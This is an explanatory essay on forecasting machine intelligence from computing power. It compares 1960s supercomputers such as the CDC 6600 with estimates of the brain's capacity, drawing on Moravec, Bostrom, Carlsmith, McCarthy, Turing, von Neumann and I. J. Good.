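# Supercomputers of the 1960s, the human brain, and forecasting machine intelligence from Moore's law

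## The argument from computing power to machine intelligence

To forecast machine intelligence from computing power, a forecaster measures how many operations per second the best computers perform, estimates how many a computer would need to match a human brain, and uses the past growth of hardware to predict when computers will reach that number. The argument is that machine intelligence should arrive, or at least come within reach, at about that date. Moravec (1976) made the whole argument in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, an essay he wrote while working on computer vision as a graduate student at Stanford. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom later made their own versions, and Carlsmith (2020) re-examined the brain estimates for the foundation Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*

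The computers of the 1960s had far less computing power than the human brain is estimated to have. The CDC 6600, the fastest machine of the middle of that decade, completed a few million operations per second. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000) gives typical estimates for the brain of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, at least ten million times as many.

### Units of computing

A computer runs a program by carrying out its instructions, which are elementary steps such as adding two numbers or copying a number out of memory. Engineers long rated processors in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. A clerk who carried out one instruction every second, day and night, would need about eleven and a half days to do what a 1-MIPS machine does in one second.

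Scientific computers usually get a different rating, floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). A FLOP is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division on numbers with a fractional part. Moravec mostly uses MIPS, Carlsmith uses FLOP/s, and Bostrom often uses plain "ops". If each instruction counts as one operation, 100 million MIPS equals 10¹⁴ operations per second, but this is a convention, since one instruction may do a lot of arithmetic or none.

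A bit is the smallest unit of information, a choice between two possibilities. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. Competing estimates for the brain often differ by three orders of magnitude, or a factor of a thousand.

### Neurons, synapses and spikes

The human brain contains around 100 billion neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A neuron collects signals from thousands of other neurons through short branches called dendrites. When enough of these signals excite it, it sends its own signal along a long fibre called the axon to many other neurons.

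A neuron signals with a spike, a brief jump in the voltage across its membrane. When the voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and ions flow in. Most estimates use a simple picture in which a spike is all-or-nothing. The spike travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions with other cells, where it can release chemicals that cross a thin gap and raise or lower the next neuron's voltage. The size of this effect is the synaptic weight, which changes with use. Forecasters usually assume that most of what a brain has learned is stored in these weights, but they disagree about the number of synapses. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) uses a figure of about 5,000 per neuron, while the total of 100 trillion in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) works out to 1,000 per neuron.

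### The four steps

Bostrom's 1998 paper goes through the argument in order, with a number at each stage except the last:

1. **A figure for the machine.** The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 did 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second.
2. **A figure for the brain.** Bostrom's low value, which he takes from Moravec's work on the retina, is 10¹⁴ operations per second. For his high value he multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 5 × 10³ synapses, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and rounds the product to 10¹⁷.
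3. **A growth rate.** Computing power doubles every 12 or 18 months.
4. **An inference.** Once the hardware is there, human-level intelligence follows or soon can.

If *M* is the machine's computing power, *B* the brain's and *d* the doubling time, the time until machines match the brain is *d* × log₂(*B*/*M*). With the low estimate for the brain, *B* is 67 times *M*, so machines need about six doublings. These take six years if computing power doubles every year and nine if it doubles every 18 months, which gives Bostrom's range of 2004 to 2008. With the high estimate, the date is 2015 or 2024.

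The forecast date depends on the logarithm of the brain's computing power, so even a large error in that figure has a limited effect. A tenfold error shifts the date by only 3.3 doublings, or three to five years on Bostrom's figures. This is why forecasters have felt able to name dates while admitting that they know the brain's capacity very poorly. But Carlsmith finds estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausible, and at one doubling every two years, that range alone corresponds to about 27 years.

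Researchers measure the machine's speed by running a program and timing it. This measurement can still mislead, because a machine's peak speed, with every part busy, is usually well above its speed on a real task, and because tasks need more than speed. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation, he lacked the memory to store its 10,000 terabytes of synaptic weights and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step. Moravec and Bostrom both reply that memory and speed have grown together, at about one byte of memory for each operation per second, so a forecaster can track speed and expect memory to keep up. Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication are adequate, and warns that his figures therefore cannot be used to determine which actual computer would be sufficient.

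The figure for the brain is an estimate, and it is much less certain than the figure for a computer. No instrument measures a brain's operations per second, so researchers have to decide which features of its cells matter and count those. The estimate is too low if they leave out something that matters. Carlsmith lists several candidates, including chemicals that diffuse through the tissue, the non-neuronal cells called glia, and the electric fields that neurons create around themselves. The estimate could also be too high if the brain is inefficient, which Bostrom suspects because large pools of neurons often fire together to produce a signal that stands out from the noise. Such estimates are hard to check even for a small animal. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet as of Carlsmith's report nobody had built a simulated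 worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of conditions.

Even a good estimate of the brain's computing power would show only that this much computing is enough for machine intelligence, given the right program. A machine might need less, because the most efficient way to do a task need not resemble the brain's way. Machine intelligence could therefore arrive before computers reach the estimated figure, although people often treat the date when they reach it as the earliest possible.

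Forecasters extrapolate the growth rate of computing power from Moore's law. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (1965), Gordon Moore projected that a chip would hold 65,000 components by 1975, which meant a doubling every year. In 1975 he lowered the rate for the years ahead to a doubling every two years, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Moore's projections were for the number of components, but the forecasts need operations per second, usually per dollar, so they fail if chips stop gaining components or if extra components stop increasing speed. In 1998 Bostrom doubted that the law had much predictive power beyond about 2012, and in 2000 he called it "merely an observed regularity". His dates for reaching the higher estimate of the brain's computing power, 2015 and 2024, are both after 2012.

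The inference from computing power to intelligence is a conjecture, because a computer with the brain's throughput (the number of operations it completes per second) also needs a suitable program. The conjecture fails if nobody finds that program, or if finding it takes far more computing than running it. The second possibility is a concern in machine learning, where programmers train a system by running it a very large number of times while adjusting it. Moravec and Kurzweil knew that hardware alone was not sufficient and offered separate arguments about software. Bostrom expected neuroscience to supply the brain's learning rules and rough wiring, after which a machine could learn as a child does. He also granted that the time needed to develop the software is harder to analyse rigorously.

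### Three conclusions about hardware and intelligence

"Computers will match the brain by 2008" can mean that enough hardware will exist somewhere, that AI researchers will be able to afford it, or that there will be intelligent machines. Moravec's 1998 paper puts these roughly twenty years apart. He expected the largest supercomputers to be more than powerful enough to match the brain within a decade, and $1,000 computers to be powerful enough in the 2020s. At the pace of progress then, he expected it to take about half a century to build machines that could deal with any person on any subject as intelligently as another person would. Quoting the 2008 date as his forecast of machine intelligence therefore puts that forecast about forty years too early.

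The gap between existing and affordable hardware depends mostly on what else people want computers for. In 1998, twenty-million-dollar machines ran physics simulations that no cheaper computer could run, and Moravec saw no reason for their owners to use one to create a single artificial human when millions of real humans were available inexpensively. Bostrom allowed up to ten extra years for this, but the delay could be much longer. By Moravec's account, computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, while the power available to a typical AI program stayed at about 1 MIPS because budgets shrank and more groups shared the money.

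That history raises the question of whose computer sets the pace of AI progress, which the economist Robin Hanson put to Moravec in an exchange of comments (Hanson and Moravec, 1998). Hanson pointed out that if it is the median researcher's machine, a funder could speed up progress greatly by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. If it is instead the largest machine that any AI researcher can get, thirty years of 1-MIPS computers in ordinary laboratories explain less than they seem to. Forecasters have to choose between these assumptions before they can turn a hardware curve into a date, and most don't say which they chose.

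Enough computing power can become affordable without producing machine intelligence. In 2020 Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. A graphics processor costing about $10,000 then delivered around 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so ten of them, at about $100,000, would in theory have reached his figure. He said explicitly that this did not mean AI systems as capable as the brain were coming soon.

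### Was the obstacle hardware or ideas?

In 1976, Moravec estimated that a human nervous system had about a million times the computing power of a typical AI laboratory's computer, and he blamed this gap for much of the field's disappointing progress. He compared the problem to building aircraft. With a weak engine, builders must get every detail right before the aircraft can fly, but a stronger engine lets them fly a crude design and improve it afterwards. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. Bostrom later agreed that the hardware of the 1960s and 1970s had been too weak, calling it "pitifully inadequate".

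John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name and was Moravec's adviser, replied within three weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (McCarthy, 1976). He saw no guarantee that the field's current ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the computing power, and he thought that the computers of the day could reach it if programmed well enough. Moravec had claimed that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. McCarthy replied that somebody should then be able to demonstrate one, since a slow computer only makes a correct program slow. On Moravec's own estimates, the laboratory's machine would need 160,000 seconds, not quite two days, to process one picture of a million points completely, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. A newer model would take about nine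 hours.

This is a strong reply to the claim that the methods were ready, but a weaker one to the claim that computing power speeds up research. At two days a picture, a researcher gets through fewer than two hundred pictures a year, and Moravec argued in part that faster machines would let people test rival schemes against each other and learn from the results. McCarthy partly conceded this when he allowed that the shortest path to artificial intelligence might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

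The two men also had different tasks in mind. McCarthy's own programme was to express knowledge in mathematical logic and have machines reason from it, and reasoning may not need much throughput. Moravec was trying to make robots see. In *ripples and puddles* he grants that the view that only concepts are missing can seem plausible for reasoning but calls it "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of raw data every second. His retina figures make the point concrete. The retina handles about ten images of a million points each second, so a 1-MIPS computer working at the same rate has one instruction for every ten points. Clever programming cannot get round that except by ignoring most of the picture. (McCarthy would have ignored a good deal of it; he complained that Moravec had allowed too little for the parts a program could skip.)

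Neither view has died out. On the blog New Savanna (2026), a vision researcher describes spending months at Oxford on carefully hand-designed systems, which a simple system beat in early 2021 because its builders had used vastly more computing power to train it. The experience convinced the researcher of the importance of computing power, an idea the researcher then found in Moravec's 1976 essay. This is one person's experience, and somebody still had to devise the simple system.

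McCarthy's view had not changed thirty years later. In *WHAT IS ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE?* (McCarthy, 2007), he held that the computers of the 1970s had been fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". If hardware is the obstacle, a curve of computing power against time can help predict when intelligent machines will come. But McCarthy reported that most AI researchers thought fundamental new ideas were necessary, and he concluded that nobody could predict the date.

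## What the supercomputers of the 1960s could do

The fastest computers of the 1960s performed between about 100,000 and a few tens of millions of arithmetic operations per second. AI researchers mostly worked on smaller machines, so the hardware that Moravec and McCarthy argued about was much slower than the best available.

Nuclear weapons laboratories ordered the first of these supercomputers. Remington Rand's Univac division built LARC for the laboratory at Livermore, California, which used it to solve differential equations. *UNIVAC LARC* (1961), part of a survey of computers by the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories (BRL), lists 4 microseconds (millionths of a second) for an addition and 8 for a multiplication, which is 250,000 additions or 125,000 multiplications per second. A table at George Mason University lists 500,000 FLOP/s for a version of LARC with two processors. Livermore's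 second processor handled input and output, so the BRL figures fit its machine better.

IBM built Stretch, officially the 7030, for the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. The company promised a machine 100 times as fast as its 704, but by IBM's account Stretch was only 30 to 40 times as fast. IBM cut the price from $13.5 million to $7.8 million and lost money on every one it sold. Stretch could do more than 30 billion multiplications in a day, or about 350,000 per second. IBM also says Stretch finished a weapons calculation of more than 100 billion operations in about a day. That is a higher rate, over a million operations per second, presumably because many of the operations were quicker than multiplications. Britain's Atlas, which Ferranti and the University of Manchester put into service in 1962, was in roughly the same class.

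Control Data delivered the first CDC 6600 in October 1964. Seymour Cray led the design, and James Thornton did most of the detailed work. According to the Computer History Museum's *CDC 6600's Five Year Reign*, the company sold about 100 of them, and nothing surpassed the 6600 until Cray's CDC 7600 in 1969.

| Machine | Year | Speed | Main memory | Transistors | Price | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
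| UNIVAC LARC | 1960 | 250,000 additions/s | 30,000 words of 12 decimal digits | – | $6 million (basic system) | Weapons physics |
| IBM 7030 Stretch | 1961 | 350,000 multiplications/s | 2 megabytes | 170,000 | $7.8 million | Weapons, codebreaking |
| CDC 6600 | 1964 | 3 MIPS (peak 10) | Up to 131,072 words of 60 bits, about 1 megabyte | 400,000 | $7–10 million | Weapons, physics, weather |
| CDC 7600 | 1969 | 36 million FLOP/s (peak) | – | – | – | Weapons, weather |

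The memory figure for Stretch comes from the Computer History Museum's *7030 Engineering Console (IBM Stretch)*. A word is the unit of data a machine handles at once, and its size varied between designs.

### How the CDC 6600 got its speed

The Control Data 6600 used both faster circuits and parallel operation, the two main ways to build a more advanced computer when the project began in 1960 (Thornton 1964, *Parallel operation in the Control Data 6600*).

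Its clock, the regular pulse that times each step, ticked every 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), or ten million times per second. Control Data reached this rate with silicon transistors, which had just become available. They switched quickly and tolerated more heat than the germanium ones in earlier machines, so the engineers could pack them densely. Dense packing reduced signal delays by shortening the wires between components, but it created so much heat that the engineers cooled the machine with Freon, a refrigerant.

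The 6600's clock ticked every 100 nanoseconds, but a multiplication took ten ticks and a division took 29. In a simpler computer, the rest of the program waits until such an operation finishes. Cray and Thornton gave the central processor ten functional units, separate circuits that each did one kind of work: two multipliers, a divider, a floating-point adder, an integer adder, two units for memory addresses and counting, and one each for logic, shifts and jumps to another point in the program. While one unit multiplied, others could add, count or fetch data.

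A control circuit called the scoreboard kept this in order. For each instruction in sequence, it checked that the unit it needed was free and that no unfinished instruction had already reserved the register for the result. (A register is a small, fast store inside the processor, and the 6600 had 24.) If both checks passed, the scoreboard sent the instruction to its unit even if the input data weren't ready, so that later instructions could move up. In *Design of a Computer*, Thornton (1970) expected at least two or three units to be busy at once in a typical program.

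Each bank of magnetic-core memory took 1,000 nanoseconds, or ten clock ticks, to read a word and get ready for the next. The designers so split the memory into 32 banks and put consecutive words in different banks, which let the processor request a new word every 100 nanoseconds while earlier requests were still in progress. The processor also kept recent instructions, up to 32 short ones, in a stack, so a program could repeat a short loop without fetching its instructions again.

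The 6600 also had ten peripheral processors, small computers with 4,096 words of memory each. They read the input, drove the printers and disks, and ran the operating system, which left the central processor free for arithmetic. Ten complete computers would have been expensive, so these ten shared one set of arithmetic circuits. The working state of all ten moved around a ring of registers that Thornton calls a barrel, and each processor got one 100-nanosecond turn at the shared circuits every 1,000 nanoseconds. A memory access took 1,000 nanoseconds anyway, so waiting between turns slowed the processors little.

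### Why the ratings of the 6600 disagree

Published ratings of the 6600 include 2, 3 and 10 MIPS, and 1, 3 and 10 million FLOP/s. Most come with no explanation of how they were obtained, but we can work out what each could mean from the timings of the functional units.

George Mason University's table and *Control Data 6600*, in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, both give the 10 MIPS figure, which is a peak speed. The clock ticked ten million times per second. The University of Edinburgh's *Computer Architecture Simulation & Visualisation* explains that the scoreboard could issue at most one instruction per tick. A program could run at the peak rate only while a unit and a register were free for every instruction.

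The Computer History Museum's figure of 3 MIPS looks like a sustained speed. The number of instructions finished per second equals the number in progress divided by the average time each takes. Many instructions took 300 or 400 nanoseconds, but multiplications took 1,000, and Thornton's list of execution times gives 800 or 900 for a conditional jump, which sends the program to a different instruction if a test succeeds. If the average was 700 nanoseconds and two or three units were busy, the machine finished about three or four million instructions per second. A program with more jumps or more waiting would run at nearer 2 MIPS.

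The Computer History Museum's *CDC 6600 operator console and quadrant* rates the machine at 10 million FLOP/s, but it could not have done floating-point arithmetic that fast. Floating-point addition took 400 nanoseconds, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Functional units in the CDC 6600*, so the single adder could do 2.5 million additions per second. The two multipliers together could do 2 million multiplications per second. Chips and Cheese's *Inside Control Data Corporation's CDC 6600* notes that the units were not pipelined, so each had to finish one operation before starting another. The maximum was therefore about 4.5 million additions and multiplications per second, and the divider would raise it only slightly. The museum's figure is most likely the peak rate of ten million instructions per second, mislabelled as floating-point operations.

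George Mason University lists a "peak speed" of 3 million FLOP/s, which is only two thirds of the ceiling. A well-written program might have come close to 3 million. A simple loop that multiplies two lists of numbers pair by pair and adds up the products does two floating-point operations per pass, then jumps back to the start. The jump takes at least 800 nanoseconds, so even if everything else fully overlaps with it, the loop cannot exceed 2.5 million FLOP/s. A programmer could do better by handling several pairs in each pass. A program runs at the rated 1 million FLOP/s if every multiplication needs the result of the one before, because then the second multiplier doesn't help.

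The supercomputers of the 1960s ran at about 3 MIPS and did roughly 1 to 3 million FLOP/s on real work. A forecast that starts from 10 million FLOP/s rather than 1 million gives a date 3.3 doubling times earlier.

The prices differ mainly because buyers chose different equipment. The National Center for Atmospheric Research's *CDC 6600* gives a price of around $7 million, and the center's own machine had 65,000 words of memory, half the maximum. The Computer History Museum's price of $10 million is for a machine with a similar amount of fast memory plus two million words of slower, optional core storage, which Control Data introduced well after the first deliveries. Dr. Dobb's gives a range of $7 million to $10 million, depending on options.

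### Who used the supercomputers, and what AI researchers had

Thornton traces the demand for machines of this size to the need to solve systems of simultaneous equations. Physicists who simulate an explosion or the flow of air divide space into points and solve equations that link them, and more points give a closer approximation. Thornton assumes that solution time grows with the cube of the number of unknowns, so doubling the unknowns would make the job take eight times as long. He quotes Sidney Fernbach of the Livermore laboratory as saying that a single run could take many hours even on the most advanced computer, and that a design study might need many runs.

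Cray's customers also had the money. Dr. Dobb's describes them as the top of the American weapons and intelligence establishment, for whom "funding was rarely an issue". Some of the machines went to civilian scientists. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, took the third 6600 in January 1965, according to the online research file *CDC 6600*, and NCAR used the seventh for its first model of the global atmosphere.

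A laboratory that bought a supercomputer might also have to write its operating system. Early in 1965, NCAR's staff found that neither of Control Data's two operating systems could run more than one of their ten test programs. They wrote their own, using a simulated 6600 on an older Control Data machine because the real one had not arrived. A small AI group would have found that hard to do.

The AI laboratories at MIT and Stanford relied mainly on the PDP-6 and its successor, the PDP-10, which were much cheaper computers from Digital Equipment Corporation. Their speeds ranged from well under 1 MIPS to about 1 MIPS, depending on the model. Researchers used them through time-sharing, in which a computer switches rapidly between programs run by people at different terminals. If ten people were running programs on a half-MIPS machine, each got an average of 50,000 instructions per second, one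 sixtieth of the 6600's sustained rate.

Time-sharing was valuable for AI in its own right because researchers who were still working out what a program should do needed to change it and try again within minutes. Physicists with a settled set of equations, by contrast, could leave a job to run for hours. Supercomputers could be time-shared too, and Malcolm Harrison and Jacob Schwartz at New York University's Courant Institute wrote a time-sharing system for the 6600. But much of the 6600's hardware was designed for floating-point arithmetic and was of little use to AI programs that manipulated symbols.

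If the older PDP-10 at Stanford ran at half a MIPS and its instructions did about as much work as the 6600's, a 6600 without other users would have been six times as fast. It would have cut the 160,000 seconds that Moravec allowed for one picture to about seven and a half hours. On George Mason University's ratings, a CDC 7600 would have been twelve times as fast as the 6600. Its speed came from a 27.5-nanosecond clock and pipelined units, which the University of Edinburgh's *The CDC 7600 central processor* describes. The best machine of the decade would therefore have been about seventy times as fast as the PDP-10, but Moravec thought AI needed a million times more computing power, so poor access to supercomputers explains only a small part of that gap.

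### The CDC 6600 and the fastest machine of 2026

The TOP500 project ranks supercomputers twice a year by their speed on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a benchmark that times the solution of a large system of linear equations. Thornton gives this kind of problem as a reason for building the 6600. LineShine, in Shenzhen, China, tops the November 2026 list with a sustained speed of 2.198 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s (TOP500, 2026). That is about 80 percent of its theoretical peak, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026).

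LineShine is about 730 billion times as fast as the 6600, which ran at 3 million FLOP/s. The 6600's figure does not come from HPL, so the ratio is accurate only to within a factor of a few. Most of the gain comes from the number of processor cores. LineShine has 13.8 million, each of which does about 160 billion FLOP/s, or some 53,000 times as much as the 6600. Clock speed accounts for a factor of only 155 of that, since the cores run at 1.55 billion ticks per second, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). The remaining factor of about 340 comes from doing more arithmetic per tick. LineShine's speed also depends heavily on the task. On HPCG, a benchmark that moves much more data for each operation, it reaches 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, one hundredth of its HPL result.

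## How the brain was compared with computers in the 1950s and 1960s

Nobody could time a brain the way engineers timed the CDC 6600, so mathematicians in the 1950s and 1960s compared brains with computers in other ways. Alan Turing compared their storage. John von Neumann compared the size, speed and power consumption of single components, and I. J. Good worked out what a full set of artificial neurons would cost. Later brain estimates use many of the same quantities, but none of the three men combined them to estimate how many operations per second a computer would need to match the brain. Turing and Good gave dates for machine intelligence, but neither derived his date from a rate of hardware growth.

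### Turing on storage and programming

In a September 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, von Neumann compared computers with the brain by counting their parts. He estimated that the central nervous system has about 10¹⁰ neurons, a tenth of the round figure used today. By a comparable count, the computers of the time had a few thousand or a few tens of thousands of elements, and he called them "smaller in the sense which really matters".

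In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test, the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He believed that in about fifty years, computers with 10⁹ bits of storage would play well enough that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions. That is roughly six thousand times the storage of the Manchester computer he was using, which held about 165,000 bits.

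Turing based his figure of 10⁹ bits on estimates of the brain's storage, which ranged from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He favoured the low end, and thought that people used only a very small fraction of this storage for the higher types of thinking and probably most of it for retaining visual impressions. He would be surprised if the imitation game needed more than 10⁹ bits, "at any rate against a blind man". For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits. He offered no evidence for the size of the fraction, and the same reasoning from the high end of the range would have given a much larger figure.

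Turing thought that a store of 10⁷ bits was practicable in 1950. Fourteen years later, the largest main memory on a CDC 6600 held about 7.9 million bits, close to that figure but less than a hundredth of what he wanted for the imitation game.

Turing also thought that computers probably did not need to be any faster. The parts of a computer that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, which he thought left a margin of safety to cover losses of speed elsewhere. In the imitation game, a machine only has to type its answers at a human pace. In his sample exchange, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets the sum wrong.

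A thousandfold speed advantage per component would be far from enough to imitate a whole brain. If 10¹⁰ neurons work at the same time and a computer handles them one at a time, a thousand times faster than each neuron works, the computer is ten million times too slow. Turing's claim therefore depends on a program being able to hold a conversation while reproducing only a tiny part of the brain's activity. He reached his low figure partly by leaving out vision, the task that later convinced Moravec that computers were far too slow.

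Turing expected programming to be the main problem, and he used the storage figure to estimate the work. He wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that about sixty people might finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away. If "digits" means binary digits and all sixty worked every day, they would write 60 × 1,000 × 365 × 50, or 1.1 × 10⁹ bits, by the year 2000, about enough to fill a store of 10⁹ bits. With a five-day week, the job would need 77 people.

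The sum is based on people writing everything in the store by hand. Turing wrote that "some more expeditious method seems desirable" and proposed programming something like a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain contained "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", so that the starting program would be short. He assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child. He had taught a few things to a simple machine of this kind, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

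Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views. In predicting a date, he assumed that engineers would provide enough storage in fifty years, which he thought likely, and that programmers would find a quicker method than writing a billion digits. He gave no rate of progress for either.

### Von Neumann on neurons and transistors

Von Neumann made a much more detailed comparison in *The Computer & the Brain* (1958), a short book that he left unfinished when he died in 1957. He treated the neuron as a component that does a job like that of a transistor or a vacuum tube, the older device that transistors replaced. A neuron performs the logical operation "and" if it needs to receive two pulses, or spikes, at once before it sends its own, and "or" if one is enough. He then compared the components on speed, volume and power.

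| Measure | Neuron | Artificial component | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction time | About 10⁻² seconds | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ seconds | Artificial, by 10⁴ to 10⁵ |
| Volume | 10⁻⁷ cm³ | 10 to 100 cm³ (transistor) | Neuron, by 10⁸ to 10⁹ |
| Power | 10⁻⁹ watts | 0.1 watts (transistor), 5 to 10 watts (tube) | Neuron, by 10⁸ to 10⁹ |

Von Neumann estimated the average neuron's volume and power by dividing the brain's volume, about a litre, and its power, about 10 watts, by 10¹⁰ neurons. He based the transistor's volume on the space that a few thousand of them took up in a machine, including everything packed around them, because using a bare transistor's volume would have made the comparison too favourable to the machine.

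Von Neumann's speed figure depends on what counts as a neuron's reaction time. A pulse arriving at a synapse can trigger a new pulse within a few tenths of a millisecond, but the neuron then needs about 15 milliseconds to recover before it can respond normally. Von Neumann used the recovery time because a machine component is useful only if it is ready for the next signal. If he had used the shorter time, his estimate of the speed advantage of artificial parts would have dropped to between 100 and 1,000 times.

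Von Neumann divided the brain's advantage in component size by its disadvantage in speed and got a net factor of about 10⁴ in the brain's favour. Nerve tissue could therefore perform about ten thousand times as many elementary actions per second as a computer of the same volume or power. A whole brain's advantage over a whole computer was smaller, because the computers were much larger than brains and used more power.

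Von Neumann did not make the second comparison, but his figures allow it. A large computer with 10⁴ active components, each able to react 10⁶ to 10⁷ times per second, could perform at most 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ actions per second. The brain's 10¹⁰ neurons, each responding 100 times per second, could perform 10¹². The computers of the mid-1950s were therefore only 10 to 100 times behind the brain, assuming that one transistor action is equivalent to one neuron response and that all the components and neurons are active at once.

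Von Neumann doubted that a neuron was equivalent to a single computer component. A typical neuron receives pulses through many synapses, and it might respond to particular combinations of pulses or to where on the cell they arrive. If so, he argued, synapses should be counted instead of neurons, which would raise the number of basic components in the brain by a factor "like 10 to 100". He also warned that some work has to be done in sequence, so a machine with many slow parts can't always replace one with few fast parts.

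His estimate of the brain's memory was 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits, 280,000 times the highest estimate Turing mentioned. He assumed that each of the 10¹⁰ neurons takes in about 14 bits per second, that a life lasts 60 years, or about 2 × 10⁹ seconds, and that the brain never truly erases anything. Computers of the time held 10⁵ to 10⁶ bits.

This figure is hard to believe. If memory is stored in the synapses, as most later forecasters assume, each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would have to hold 2.8 million bits. The estimate rests on poor assumptions. A neuron that receives a signal need not store it, and most neurons receive their signals from other neurons, so the sum counts much of the same information many times. Von Neumann called the estimate rough and acknowledged that nobody knew where in the nervous system memory was. The possibilities he considered included changes in how easily a neuron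 responds and changes in the connections between neurons.

The book forecasts hardware progress only for components. Von Neumann expected their reaction times to fall to between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ seconds within a decade, which would have made them up to a thousand times faster than the slower parts then in use. He did not use this to predict when a computer would match the brain.

### Good on the cost of an artificial brain

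The British mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good predicted when machine intelligence would arrive, and changed his dates several times. In a 1959 report quoted by Open Philanthropy (2016), he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between 1972 and 1989. This assumed success within a hundred years, which he thought more likely than not. He was interested because he expected a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, to design a better one, which would design a better one still, leading to an "explosion" of progress.

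Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good guessed 1978, "for what it is worth". He estimated the machine's cost from the size of the brain. He expected it to be high because the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has some 10¹⁰ neurons with perhaps a hundred dendrites each. But he allowed that he might have overestimated the cost, since future electronics would work about a million times as fast as neurons and the machine might need fewer components.

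Good thought the hard part was reaching the intelligence of a small lizard, because evolution took billions of years to produce a human baby and our ancestors were human for only about the last million. He inferred that anyone who could build a machine with a lizard's intelligence could probably build one with a baby's "at many times the expense", and a baby Newton for a small percentage more. This is an early version of the inference from computing capacity to intelligence, because it treats most of the difference between a lizard and a person as a difference in size. The evolutionary argument gives it some support, but a short time in evolution need not mean a small change in design. Good mentioned in his notes that a brain above a certain size might have insuperable problems of organisation, and that a colleague had warned him that experiments with small artificial networks might be misleading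 about large ones.

Good wrote that research on artificial intelligence was speeding up because of better computers and better programming techniques, "especially the latter". His evidence was that programs could play draughts and prove elementary theorems. One had proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by comparing the triangle with its own mirror image. Good considered this proof better than the one its programmers would have thought of. But he suspected that programming alone might not be enough, and that builders might need a machine with a brain-like network in which many parts worked at once.

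In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. He calculated that simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost $100 billion, at $10 per artificial neuron, which implies 10¹⁰ neurons.

Ten dollars was optimistic for the technology of the time. A CDC 6600 cost $7 million to $10 million and contained about 400,000 transistors, so the complete machine cost $17.50 to $25 per transistor. An artificial neuron with thousands of adjustable connections would have needed many transistors, or some much cheaper way to make the connections. Good suggested using tiny radio transmitters and receivers. Two artificial neurons would be connected if they were tuned to about the same frequency, and the machine would learn by improving the tuning.

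Good didn't expect anyone to provide $100 billion. An economist had valued John Maynard Keynes at no less than £100,000 million to the world, so Good jokingly made the "keynes" a unit of money and doubted that more than a thousandth of one would be available. That sum, £100 million or about $280 million at the exchange rate of the time, would have bought 28 million of his artificial neurons, less than a third of 1 percent of the number needed for the whole brain. To build the full network on that budget, each neuron would have had to cost under three cents.

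Good also responded to the view that such a machine would be pointless. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden had argued on television that it is easier to make human brains by the usual method than to build a machine with a man's intelligence. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that spending twice as much would produce an ultraintelligent one. His reply depends on a doubling of cost having so large an effect, and he gave no reason to expect that.

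Good next considered how many parts would have to work at once. He expected large computers to reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, which would make them about a million times faster than the brain. By his revised figure, the cortex has about five billion neurons. At that speed, one electronic unit could do the work of a million neurons, so 5,000 units could keep up with the cortex. But each neuron has thousands of synapses, and a machine that had to handle them separately would need millions of units. Good did not write out this calculation, but he concluded that the machine would probably have to be "ultraparallel", and guessed that only a machine with millions of parallel units could match the brain's ability to recall what it knows.

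His own objection to this argument was that the brain might perform far more operations per second than a computer would need. Neurons are unreliable and some die, so the brain must duplicate much of its work. A machine made of reliable parts could do without this duplication. He thought it "just possible" that the machine would not have to be ultraparallel.

Clock speeds rose much more slowly than Good expected. The CDC 7600 of 1969 ran at about 36 million cycles per second, and the cores of LineShine, the fastest supercomputer of 2026, run at 1.55 billion. His prediction about parallelism was much more accurate, since LineShine has 13.8 million cores.

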